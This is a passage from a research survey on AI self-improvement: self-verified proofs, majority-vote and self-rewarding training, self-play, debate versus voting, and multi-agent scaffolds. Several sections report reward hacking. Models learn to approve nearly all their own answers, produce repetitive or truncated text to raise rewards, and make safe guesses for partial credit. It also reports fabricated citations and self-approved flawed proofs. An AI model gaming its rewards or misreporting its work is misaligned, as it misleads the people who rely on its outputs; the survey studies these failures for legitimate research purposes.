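| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% technically correct, 6.5% correct and answering the intended question |

The Erdős percentages are based on the 200 solutions that the experts could definitely mark as right or wrong. The experts found fundamental flaws in 137, so more than two thirds of these proofs, all of which the system had approved, were wrong.

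This could happen even if the verifier was not much worse on these problems. Aletheia rejected or gave up on 488 of the 700. If all of those attempts would have been wrong, it caught 78% of the 625 flawed attempts and raised the share of correct solutions from about 9% of all attempts to 31.5% of the approved ones. If a filter passed every correct solution and the same 22% of wrong ones, but the generator was right 80% of the time, about 95% of the approved solutions would be correct. A self-approved proof is therefore less likely to be correct on a harder problem, even if the checking is just as good.

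Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 proved something other than what Erdős had meant, often something trivial. Usually the problem used a term with more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had told Aletheia which convention the database followed. A verifier that interprets the problem the same way the generator does will approve such a proof.

That left 13 meaningful solutions. Nine were already in the literature and four seemed new, though two of those four solved only part of a problem. The count of new solutions had fallen from nine as experts found earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, puts the count at five. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own. Five mathematicians marked Aletheia's first proof for one of the four problems, and one rejected it because it left out the proof of a step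 that the others considered standard.

The database mixes easy and very hard problems, and later models are considerably stronger, so these figures aren't a success rate for research mathematics in general. Aletheia did better work on other problems. It calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights with no human help on the mathematics, and its solution became the basis of a research paper. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. *QED* (2026), an open-source system that divides the work among several agents, produced complete and original solutions to five of 18 research projects that experts had proposed.

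Research also depends on outside information. Without web search, Aletheia often cited papers that didn't exist. After training in how to search, it made fewer such mistakes but still cited real papers for results they don't contain. Catching those errors requires reading the cited papers, not just having the verifier judge the argument.

Developers of these systems still leave the final decision to people. *Bolzano* (October 2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open problems in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. The system extracts the problems from papers and searches for proofs without human guidance, but people have to assess its results.

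## Does training on self-made signals add ability?

Training a model on its own signals could improve everything it does afterwards, not just one answer, but it could also build the model's mistakes into its weights. In short runs, Tan and colleagues found that rewarding agreement with the majority raised accuracy, while using the model's own verdicts as the reward cut it in half. Longer runs show whether such gains last, and repeated attempts at the same problems show whether the model has learned to solve anything new.

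### Rewarding the majority answer

In majority-vote training, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the model's most common sampled answer and 0 otherwise.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what each step of this training does. The training maximises

average reward − β · (distance from the current model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how strongly the training resists change. The best solution multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share p, its weight becomes p·e^(1/β), while the other answers keep their combined weight of 1 − p. The new share is therefore

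p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose the 40% answer is wrong and the right one starts at 30%. After three training steps, the right answer's share falls to about 3.5%, and the chance that it appears at least once in eight attempts falls from 94% to 25%.

Real training takes smaller steps than these ideal ones, but in the same direction. The formula measures distance from the latest version of the model, so the total change has no limit. A penalty for moving away from the original model would cap the share at 64% with β = 1, but with β = 0.1 the cap is above 99.9%.

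### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version at first matched or outperformed the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

They varied four training settings, including the penalty for change, across five rewards that use only the model's own signals. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes another project's majority-vote run, in which the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

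The rewards failed in different ways, because each one can rise without the answers getting better:

| Reward | Another way to raise it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Repeat the same wrong answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | Write less | Answers became too short |
| Low uncertainty about each word | Repeat predictable words | Answers filled with repetition |

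A model that grades its own work can also raise its grades by becoming more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a model that learned to answer yes to almost every question about whether its answers met the requirements. Its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

But self-grading can work when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded them according to their own verdicts. Around step 200, the models began to exploit the verdicts, which became less accurate, but accuracy then recovered and the models kept getting better at the puzzles. One model that already followed instructions well improved from just above 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues class this reward as external because checking the arithmetic is easier than finding the solution.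 But the model does the checking, so a closed loop succeeded here, on the kind of task where Stav and colleagues found that revision helps.

To see what the training changes, He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, rewarding confidence. Out of 25 problems, the model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original most likely answer. This effect, called sharpening, improves accuracy only where the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness.

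How long a model lasts before collapsing also depends on that confidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without further training failed by step 40, while a much smaller Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions gave mostly accurate rewards throughout its run. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the 1,000-step figure can't be applied to current frontier models, which might last much longer. But the formula gives no reason to expect them to correct mistakes they make confidently.

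### Why small datasets are safer

In experiments by He et al., majority-vote training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, even after 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

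Majority votes are therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems just before it answers them. Training a model on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, without their answers, improved its accuracy on those problems and on a different competition.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these answers still raised accuracy on two other sets of problems. The improvement can't have come from learning those answers. The model may have started giving answers in the expected format, or choosing its most likely answer more consistently on problems where it was already right. In either case, a higher score after self-training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from its self-made labels.

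### Models that write their own problems

In some self-play systems, one model both writes the problems and solves them, so people don't have to supply the questions. These systems differ mainly in where the correct answers come from.

In Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, introduced, they come from running code:

1. The model proposes a short program and an input, such as a function that sorts a list in descending order and the list [3, 1, 2].
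2. Python runs the program and records the output, [3, 2, 1]. The system discards programs that fail.
3. The model tries to predict the output. In other tasks it has to work out the input or write the program.
4. Python checks the answer, and the solver earns a reward if it is right.
5. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This favours problems that are hard but solvable.

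In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues trained models through self-play, using no human-written problems or answers. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across coding and mathematics tests. The training carried over to mathematics, which the self-play didn't cover. These results are evidence that models can learn without human data, but they don't show whether models can learn without external verification, because Python supplied the correct answers.

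R-Zero, as He and colleagues describe it, has a similar structure but treats the solver's majority vote as the correct answer. It rewards the proposer for questions on which the solver is about 50% confident. These questions are useful practice for a solver that learns from true answers, but R-Zero's solver learns from its own votes, and the majority is least reliable on these questions.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two jobs that Python does in Absolute Zero, filtering the problems and checking the answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs it had written. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, whose programs always give the same output. The table shows accuracy when the proposer and solver had the same kind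 of reward:

| Source of reward | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| The model's own outputs | On | 67% | 60% |
| True outputs | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| The model's own outputs | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Self-made rewards worked almost as well as true ones when the filter was on. Without the filter, the solver trained on agreement among its own answers ended up giving the same answer every time, which received the full reward but was almost always wrong.

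The solver that learned from true outputs failed in Python for a different reason. Some Python programs print different results on different runs, for example because the order of words in a set can vary. Without the filter, the proposer wrote many such programs, so the "true" output stopped being a useful target. The toy language has no such programs, and the solver neither collapsed nor improved much there.

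Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the choice of reward. That fits their results, but the filter runs code, so it is also an external check. It tests whether a question has a definite answer without giving the solver the answer. This provides less help than an answer key, but it was enough to keep self-rewarding stable for the length of these runs.

The filter had to be strict. When it let through 5% of the bad programs, the self-made reward began to diverge from true accuracy during training. Test accuracy barely changed, so a loop that monitored only its test scores would have missed this early warning. When the filter let through 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%.

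Even with the strictest filter, fewer than 1% of the programs proposed late in training were valid, new and suitably difficult, as the training pool required. The solver went back over old problems, then stopped improving.

### Gains from one round of self-training

Self-training has produced substantial gains when it runs for a single round. *Self-Verified Distillation* trained Qwen3 models on their own solutions, using a demanding filter. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each of them through three kinds of check:

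- whether it could reconstruct the original question from the solution alone;
- whether the facts and logic were sound;
- whether the answer was correct.

It ran each check five times and kept only the solutions that passed every time. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The paper's summary gives about twice these figures because it adds the gains on two tests in each subject. When the only check was asking whether each solution was correct, also five times, the model gained 4.9 points in mathematics, so the more varied checks helped.

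The training data did not include the correct answers. But the questions came from a curated public collection, and the researchers used other problems with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Using known answers this way matters more than the source of the questions, because He and colleagues' results show that a self-trained model can be much better at one training step than at a later one.

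In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not filter solutions for correctness. They had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on all of them except empty or one-line answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming competition problems, one round raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

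The model improved because training changed how it chooses words. At some points in a program, only one continuation is right, while at others, such as the start of a function, several could work. A single randomness setting has to trade precision at the first kind of point against variety at the second. Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions with changed randomness settings and excluded unlikely words. Training on these samples made the model avoid unlikely words where only one choice was right, while still trying different approaches where several could work. Adjusting the original model's randomness without training raised its score only to 43.5%.

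*Self-Verified Distillation* found that training on unfiltered solutions made a model worse at coding, so the sampling settings probably matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues explored those settings on LiveCodeBench itself, which gave the process some outside information. On an earlier set of problems from the same source, the 30-billion-parameter model's gain was smaller, at 8.5 points. But since the training included no information about which solutions were right, most of the gain must come from better use of abilities the model already had.

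Self-trained verification, despite its name, depends on correct answers. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution. They use this to train a verifier:

1. The model criticises an attempt with the correct solution in front of it.
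2. A second copy, which sees only the attempt, learns to produce the same criticism.
3. A generator then trains by revising its answers in response to the second copy's criticism. It earns a reward when its final answer matches the known one.

The generator was an 8-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under ordinary training with correct answers. One round of the new training raised its accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, even without the verifier's help at test time. The same amount of extra ordinary training added nothing. In a separate comparison, a version in which the generator criticised itself, without any worked solutions, improved from 23.7% to 29.8%, though its reward still came from known answers.

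Wu and Raghunathan therefore show that self-criticism can help get more out of correct answers, but not that it can replace them. The reported results for all three methods come from a single round of training, so they don't show that the gains would continue if the improved model repeated the process.

### Collapse under a truthful reward

External verification doesn't guarantee stable training either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding code that ran and passed its tests. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This was one run, but the same rise and fall appeared in repeated shorter runs with this model and a smaller one.

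The problems and the reward didn't change, so Lin attributes the collapse to too much optimisation on a narrow task. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help. With a strong penalty, three successive runs each reached at least 94% but ended at 10% or lower.

Part of the problem was the training method, a basic form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. Switching to GRPO, a newer method that compares each answer with others to the same question, raised the average accuracy after ten short runs from 11.8% to 20.7%. Even with GRPO, accuracy fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. Wu and Raghunathan's ordinary training with correct answers levelled off without collapsing, so Lin's result shows only that a truthful reward can fail.

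An outside check can also accurately measure the wrong thing. *PhysEvolve* (2026) used a physics simulator that gave partial credit for near misses. On one type of prediction, the model received an average reward of 0.373 over 100 rounds without getting any answer exactly right. On others, it learned to make safe guesses, such as that an object started at rest.

An outside check can reveal the collapse. When Lin used the test results to stop each run soon after its peak and continued from the best version, accuracy after ten runs was 22.2%, almost twice what it was without early stopping.

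A majority vote may give no warning that a model is getting worse. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used majority votes to reward an 8-billion-parameter model, and in all three runs on competition mathematics the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. In one run, between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed its collapse, the accuracy of the majority answers on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the votes became more unanimous. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

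A small amount of outside checking may be enough to prevent this. *Checking the Checkers* describes three experiments that bear on the minimum, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem:

- Rewarding the majority answer only when it passed a proof check in Lean gave almost the same average score as rewarding correct answers, 35.40 against 35.56.
- Correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.
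- A checking tool improved results even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. This worked when its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote, while using them to discard answers made results worse.

The second result suggests that the amount of outside information matters less than whether it covers the problems the model gets confidently wrong.

### Can the trained model solve new problems?

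Most of these results measure accuracy on a single attempt, which can rise without any new ability. Comparing the original and trained models over many attempts is a better test.

This test can easily show gains that aren't there. Suppose a model solves a certain problom once in 200 attempts on average. It has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. If both happen, the problem appears to have gone from impossible to possible without any training. When Xu and colleagues gave the same untrained model two sets of 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, it failed 25 problems in the first set and then solved 7 of those in the second.

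They dealt with this by combining 11 sets of attempts, for a total of 1,408 attempts at each problem, and counting a gain only if it was too large to be luck. The original model solved 22 of the 60 problems five times or fewer, including ten that it never solved. They then trained copies of the model for up to three rounds on other problems, changing only where the training signal came from:

| Training signal | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely or never solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
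|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Majority vote as a reward, before collapse was complete | +1.6 | 1 |
| Own solutions that reached the correct answer | +1.8 | 2 |
| Solutions from a stronger model, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Solutions from a stronger model helped with many problems that the original model could rarely solve, while self-training helped with almost none. Of the ten problems that the original never solved, the stronger model's solutions led to gains on five across all runs, and the different kinds of self-training together led to gains on two. With only ten problems, that difference could be due to chance.

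The third row is the most informative because the training there used an answer key, an outside check that doesn't depend on which answer the model gives most often. Even so, the training helped with only two of the 22 problems. A check can only select from what the model writes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,408 attempts and writes eight solutions, there is a 99.4% chance that all eight are wrong, so even a perfect check would usually have no correct solution to select.

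Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. On a different set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them some of the time, about 90 to 110 went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved after the model trained on its own solutions. Random variation would account for about eight. The run that used the answer key had 106 such problems, even though its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

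Xu and colleagues' training was short and changed only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training. Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest that longer training with correct answers can produce them. They tested trained models on problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. Ordinary training with correct answers raised accuracy on these problems to about 11%, and training with the verifier's criticism raised it to 14.7%. But 32 failures are weak evidence that the original model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 2% of the time would still fail all 32 attempts about half the time.

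Zhang and colleagues' method also did more than make the model's most common answer more frequent. Among the hardest programming problems, the share that their largest model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, a bigger gain than on a single attempt. Majority-vote training, by contrast, made answers less varied. However, five attempts are too few to tell whether the original model would have solved the same problems with a few hundred.

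## How much of the gain comes from the architecture?

An orchestrated system often beats a single answer from the same model, but it usually makes more calls, receives fuller instructions or has access to test results. Its architecture, meaning how the calls are arranged, may contribute little to the gain. An experiment can isolate the architecture's contribution only if it changes the arrangement and keeps the model, the computing power, the information in the prompts and the access to feedback the same.

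### What inflates an architecture's apparent gain

Switching to a stronger model can raise scores more than rearranging calls to a weaker one. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested many arrangements of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and all scored below 53%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with a single answer. A system that passes some of its work to a stronger model, as the unrestricted Gödel Agent did, can therefore improve a great deal however it arranges the calls.

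Extra information in later prompts has a similar effect. Self-Refine's gain on constrained writing disappeared once the first prompt contained the full instructions.

Access to feedback matters too. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to common-sense questions. Its accuracy fell when it revised without an answer key, but rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the key decided when to stop.

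More calls also help even if they never interact, so the fair comparison is again a majority vote with the same budget.

### Debate against a plain vote

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, and the majority answer wins. Huang and colleagues ran debates among three copies of GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school arithmetic problems in 2023, and compared them with votes that used the same number of responses:

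| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. Debate with nine responses raised accuracy to 83.0%, but a majority vote over the same number of responses reached 88.2%.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. If the counts add up to A and the right answer has a share p of them, the agent gives the right answer with probability p. It then sees n answers, including its own, of which c are right, and adds them to its counts. Its new belief in the right answer is

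p′ = (A·p + c) / (A + n)

If all the agents hold the same belief, c averages n·p, so p′ averages (A·p + n·p) / (A + n), which equals p. A debate can move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but their expected accuracy stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

In an example with five agents, two possible answers, A = 10 and p = 0.6, the agents' belief in the correct answer rises to 73% if all five initially answer correctly and falls to 40% if all five are wrong. A vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round. Using that round's five calls for new, independent answers instead would raise the vote's accuracy to 73.3%.

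The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. This holds when identical agents all see one another's answers. It also holds for an agent that sees only its own earlier answers, so the theorem covers a simple form of self-refinement.

The theorem also assumes, more questionably, that each answer counts as one vote regardless of the argument given for it. Advocates of debate expect sound arguments to persuade more agents than flawed ones, which would make beliefs drift towards the truth. The theorem therefore shows what happens if models can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and experiments have to establish whether they can.

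In Choi and colleagues' tests, five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 76.9% on seven benchmarks with a plain vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate, which used more calls. The difference came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. This fits the prediction that debate changes little on average, and it doesn't show that debate is generally harmful.

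The pattern broke when the researchers added outside information. They used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, which raised the average after five rounds of debate from about 71% to 83%. When they used the majority answer instead of the key, two-round debates reached about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

Reading other agents' answers also uses tokens that an agent could have used for reasoning. *Think More or Read More* (2026) proves, within its own model of reasoning, that at a fixed token budget voting does at least as well as debate unless reading raises the highest accuracy the agents can reach.

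Other equal-budget comparisons mostly find small differences. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Debates among three agents over three rounds beat single answers by 3.3 points on school arithmetic and 6.6 on a general knowledge test, but did no better than a vote among nine answers on either test. On common-sense questions, voting scored 2.3 points higher than debate. The debates generated about as many tokens as voting but processed 3.4 times as many in total, because the agents reread the transcript repeatedly.

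*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product attributes that the material only implied. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%, though debate again used more input text. Debate can therefore beat a vote on some tasks, but comparisons with a single answer greatly exaggerate its value.

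### Merging drafts

Mixture-of-agents outperforms debate in Wunderlich and colleagues' study. In this method, several model calls write drafts, and each call in the next layer reads all of them and writes a new draft. After a set number of layers, a final call merges the drafts into an answer.

The researchers compared 34 configurations on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They estimated computing time from both the calculations and the memory transfers each method needs, so reading drafts counted towards the budget. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the best results within about 20 times the cost of a single answer were:

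| Method | Accuracy | Gain over one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% | – |
| Majority vote | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| Debate | 70.0% | 5.7 points |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% | 7.1 points |

The vote alone accounts for 4.4 of the 7.1 points, which leaves at most 2.7 for the architecture. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also tried many configurations and reported the best, which favours methods with more settings to vary. The ranking was similar on a second benchmark, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Self-refinement scored lower than the single answer despite using more compute.

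Merging also depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. When the small model did only the final merge, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. When the small model wrote the drafts and the large model did the final merge, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

### Feedback from running code

In programming, access to test results can matter more than the system's architecture. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) built a loop in which a small model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and the model revises it in response to any error message. The loop raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

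McAndrews then used an evolutionary search to look for better pipelines. The search could change the models, the prompts and the number of revision stages, and add a call that analyses each error. Its best pipeline scored 59.9%, about four problems more than the simple loop. Results varied by around three problems from run to run, so the extra structure may have added nothing. During the search, scoring each candidate only once inflated results by 5% to 7%, because it favoured candidates that got lucky. A model of the same size that specialised in code scored 81.5% without a loop.

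The loop used the same tests that determined the final score, which made them a very strong external check. The system also used them to decide when to stop. Without that signal, every round of revision made the results worse overall, because the model often broke working programs.

Some of the gain may therefore come from having several chances to pass. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will pass at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time, without reading any error messages. To measure what the messages add, an experiment has to compare revision with blind resampling, in which the model starts again without seeing its failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) makes this comparison for small code models. It finds that blind resampling does better, and that feedback is harmful at the smaller model sizes it tests.

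*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests why. Six small models each tried to use a software tool, made a faulty call and saw the error message. Every model then became more likely to make the same call again. When they always chose the most likely next word, they reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the faulty call being in the prompt, where the model could copy it, and the error message did little to counteract this.

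Feedback has a clearer benefit when a solution improves gradually. In *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026), a study of optimising code for particular hardware, revising one program in response to measurements beat sampling many programs in parallel. Revision worked well when the model knew the programming language well, but made its output unstable when it didn't. The results for small models may therefore not apply to current frontier models, which know common languages far better.

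### Skills written by people and by models

Many agents now load "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a type of task. Skills make it easy to confuse the value of a scaffold with the value of the knowledge someone put into it.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness on 87 tasks, such as analysing scientific data or finding security flaws, and checked the results automatically. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, perhaps because models already know more of the relevant procedures there.

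On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but wrong instructions. The self-written and human-written skills had the same format, so the gain from human-written skills must come mainly from their content.

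With feedback, models can write much better skills. In a method that Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, introduced, an agent studies failed attempts, revises a skill and uses automatic test scores to help decide which revision to keep. The agent follows a "meta-skill", a set of instructions for improving skills, and can use the same process to improve the meta-skill itself. They tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

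| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model without feedback | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved with test feedback, original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Improved with test feedback, improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Feedback and the search that used it account for most of the difference between the model's worst and best skills. Improving the meta-skill added another 4.8 points, which is evidence of a modest recursive gain. The model's skills also outperformed human-written ones, but the comparison is not like for like, because SkillsBench's contributors had to write their skills independently of the tasks and without feedback from the tests.

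The harness also affects how much a model gains from skills. On the same tasks and with the same human-written skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% in Google's own harness and 52.8% in OpenHands, an open alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% in Anthropic's harness and 53.1% in OpenHands. These differences of about eight points were only 2.2 and 0.9 points without skills. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in OpenHands both with and without skills.

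Performance also depends on whether agents can find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents scored lower on SkillsBench when they had to choose which skills to load, and lower still when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones.

### When coordination helps and when it spreads errors

Agents that browse the web or edit software act over many steps, so in a multi-agent system one agent's mistake can mislead the others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements across 260 configurations. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same.

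The results depended strongly on the task. Agents working under a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse. (These are relative changes, so a 70% fall would take a success rate from 50% to 15%.) Splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent less room to reason, and the messages between agents leave out some of what each one knows. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

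Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work. The coordinator is itself a model, so this is evidence that an internal check can help. The researchers' formula for predicting performance explains only about 37% of the variation, though it identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

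Teams with a central manager did badly in a different setting, where a program scored every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up code and writing formal proofs. Teams with a manager scored below both teams of equals and independent agents on all three tasks in the comparison. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. The manager was also less useful as a checker because the program already caught bad solutions.

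Sharing findings directly helped. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a team of ten agents with a shared forum scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Both groups used the same model, number of hours and scoring program, so the difference comes from communication. The same pattern held on eight of the 12 tasks.

Larger teams were not better, because their members copied one another and settled on one approach. Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for the best of N independent attempts whose scores follow a bell curve:

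expected best score = μ + σ·a(N)

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a(N) grows slowly with N, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single team of 100 is one attempt, so its expected score is its average.

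Ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where the researchers tried both. They also beat 100 independent agents by an average of 27% across all 12 tasks, though without one difficult proof task the average gain is about 12%. In every case the scoring program picked the winner, so a system without one would need another way to identify the best team.

### Better search with a scoring function

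An architecture can also determine which attempts the system builds on. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which models repeatedly modify programs and a scoring function measures the results. The search starts from deliberately different programs and keeps the best one of each kind, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches. A small model makes about 90% of the changes, and a larger one occasionally generates a new approach based on the collection.

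LEVI had the best score on six of seven computer systems problems, such as scheduling database transactions. It cost $4.50 to $12.50 per problem, compared with $15 to $30 for earlier systems. Those systems used different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the search design. In a separate comparison with the same model and budget, LEVI matched other systems with as few as one fifteenth of the evaluations, which is stronger evidence that the design matters.

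### What the arrangement can add

Architecture contributes most when it changes which errors reach the final answer. One way to do this is to combine models that make different mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Another way is to divide a task into steps small enough for voting to keep each one accurate. MAKER did this by waiting for one answer to lead by three votes. But dividing up work has limits, as Kim and colleagues' planning results show, because separate agents can lose track of how the steps depend on one another.

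Architecture can direct a search towards promising attempts and give the model access to checks it couldn't perform alone. Independent sampling and smaller steps can help even without external verification, but the search gains of LEVI, and of Wang and colleagues' teams, depended on an external score. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision used the model's own comparisons to guide its search, but didn't test the method against alternatives given an equal budget.

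## What a loop without outside feedback converges on

A self-refinement loop can stop changing its work and give it the top score even when the result isn't what its designers intended. For example, a loop that rewrites an email has settled once new drafts stop differing from old ones, and it has met its own standard if the critic finds nothing left to fix, but whether the email works still depends on the colleague who reads it.

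Many loops settle. Repeated revision moves accuracy towards a limit, and majority-vote training pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time. It is harder to predict where a loop settles, but one simple case has an exact answer.

### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

In iterated learning, a learner forms a belief from some data and then produces new data for the next learner to learn from. Languages pass between generations in roughly this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of learners who reason by Bayes' rule converges on their prior, which is what they believed before seeing any data.

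Suppose every learner starts out 80% confident in hypothesis A and 20% confident in hypothesis B. Each hypothesis produces its typical observation, a or b, 90% of the time. A learner who sees a then has a confidence in A of

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

while a learner who sees b has a confidence in A of about 31%. The learner adopts one hypothesis at random, using these probabilities, and passes on a new observation that fits it.

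After a learner who holds A, the next one holds A 90.6% of the time. After a learner who holds B, the next one holds A 37.4% of the time. If s is the long-run share of learners who hold A, then

s = 0.906s + 0.374(1 − s)

which gives s = 80%, the same as the prior.

The equation is the same whichever hypothesis is true. If B is true and only the first learner sees a real observation, the first learner has a 37% chance of holding A, the second 57%, the third 68% and the fifth 77%. By contrast, a single learner who made ten real observations, nine of them typical of B, would favour B by more than ten million to one.

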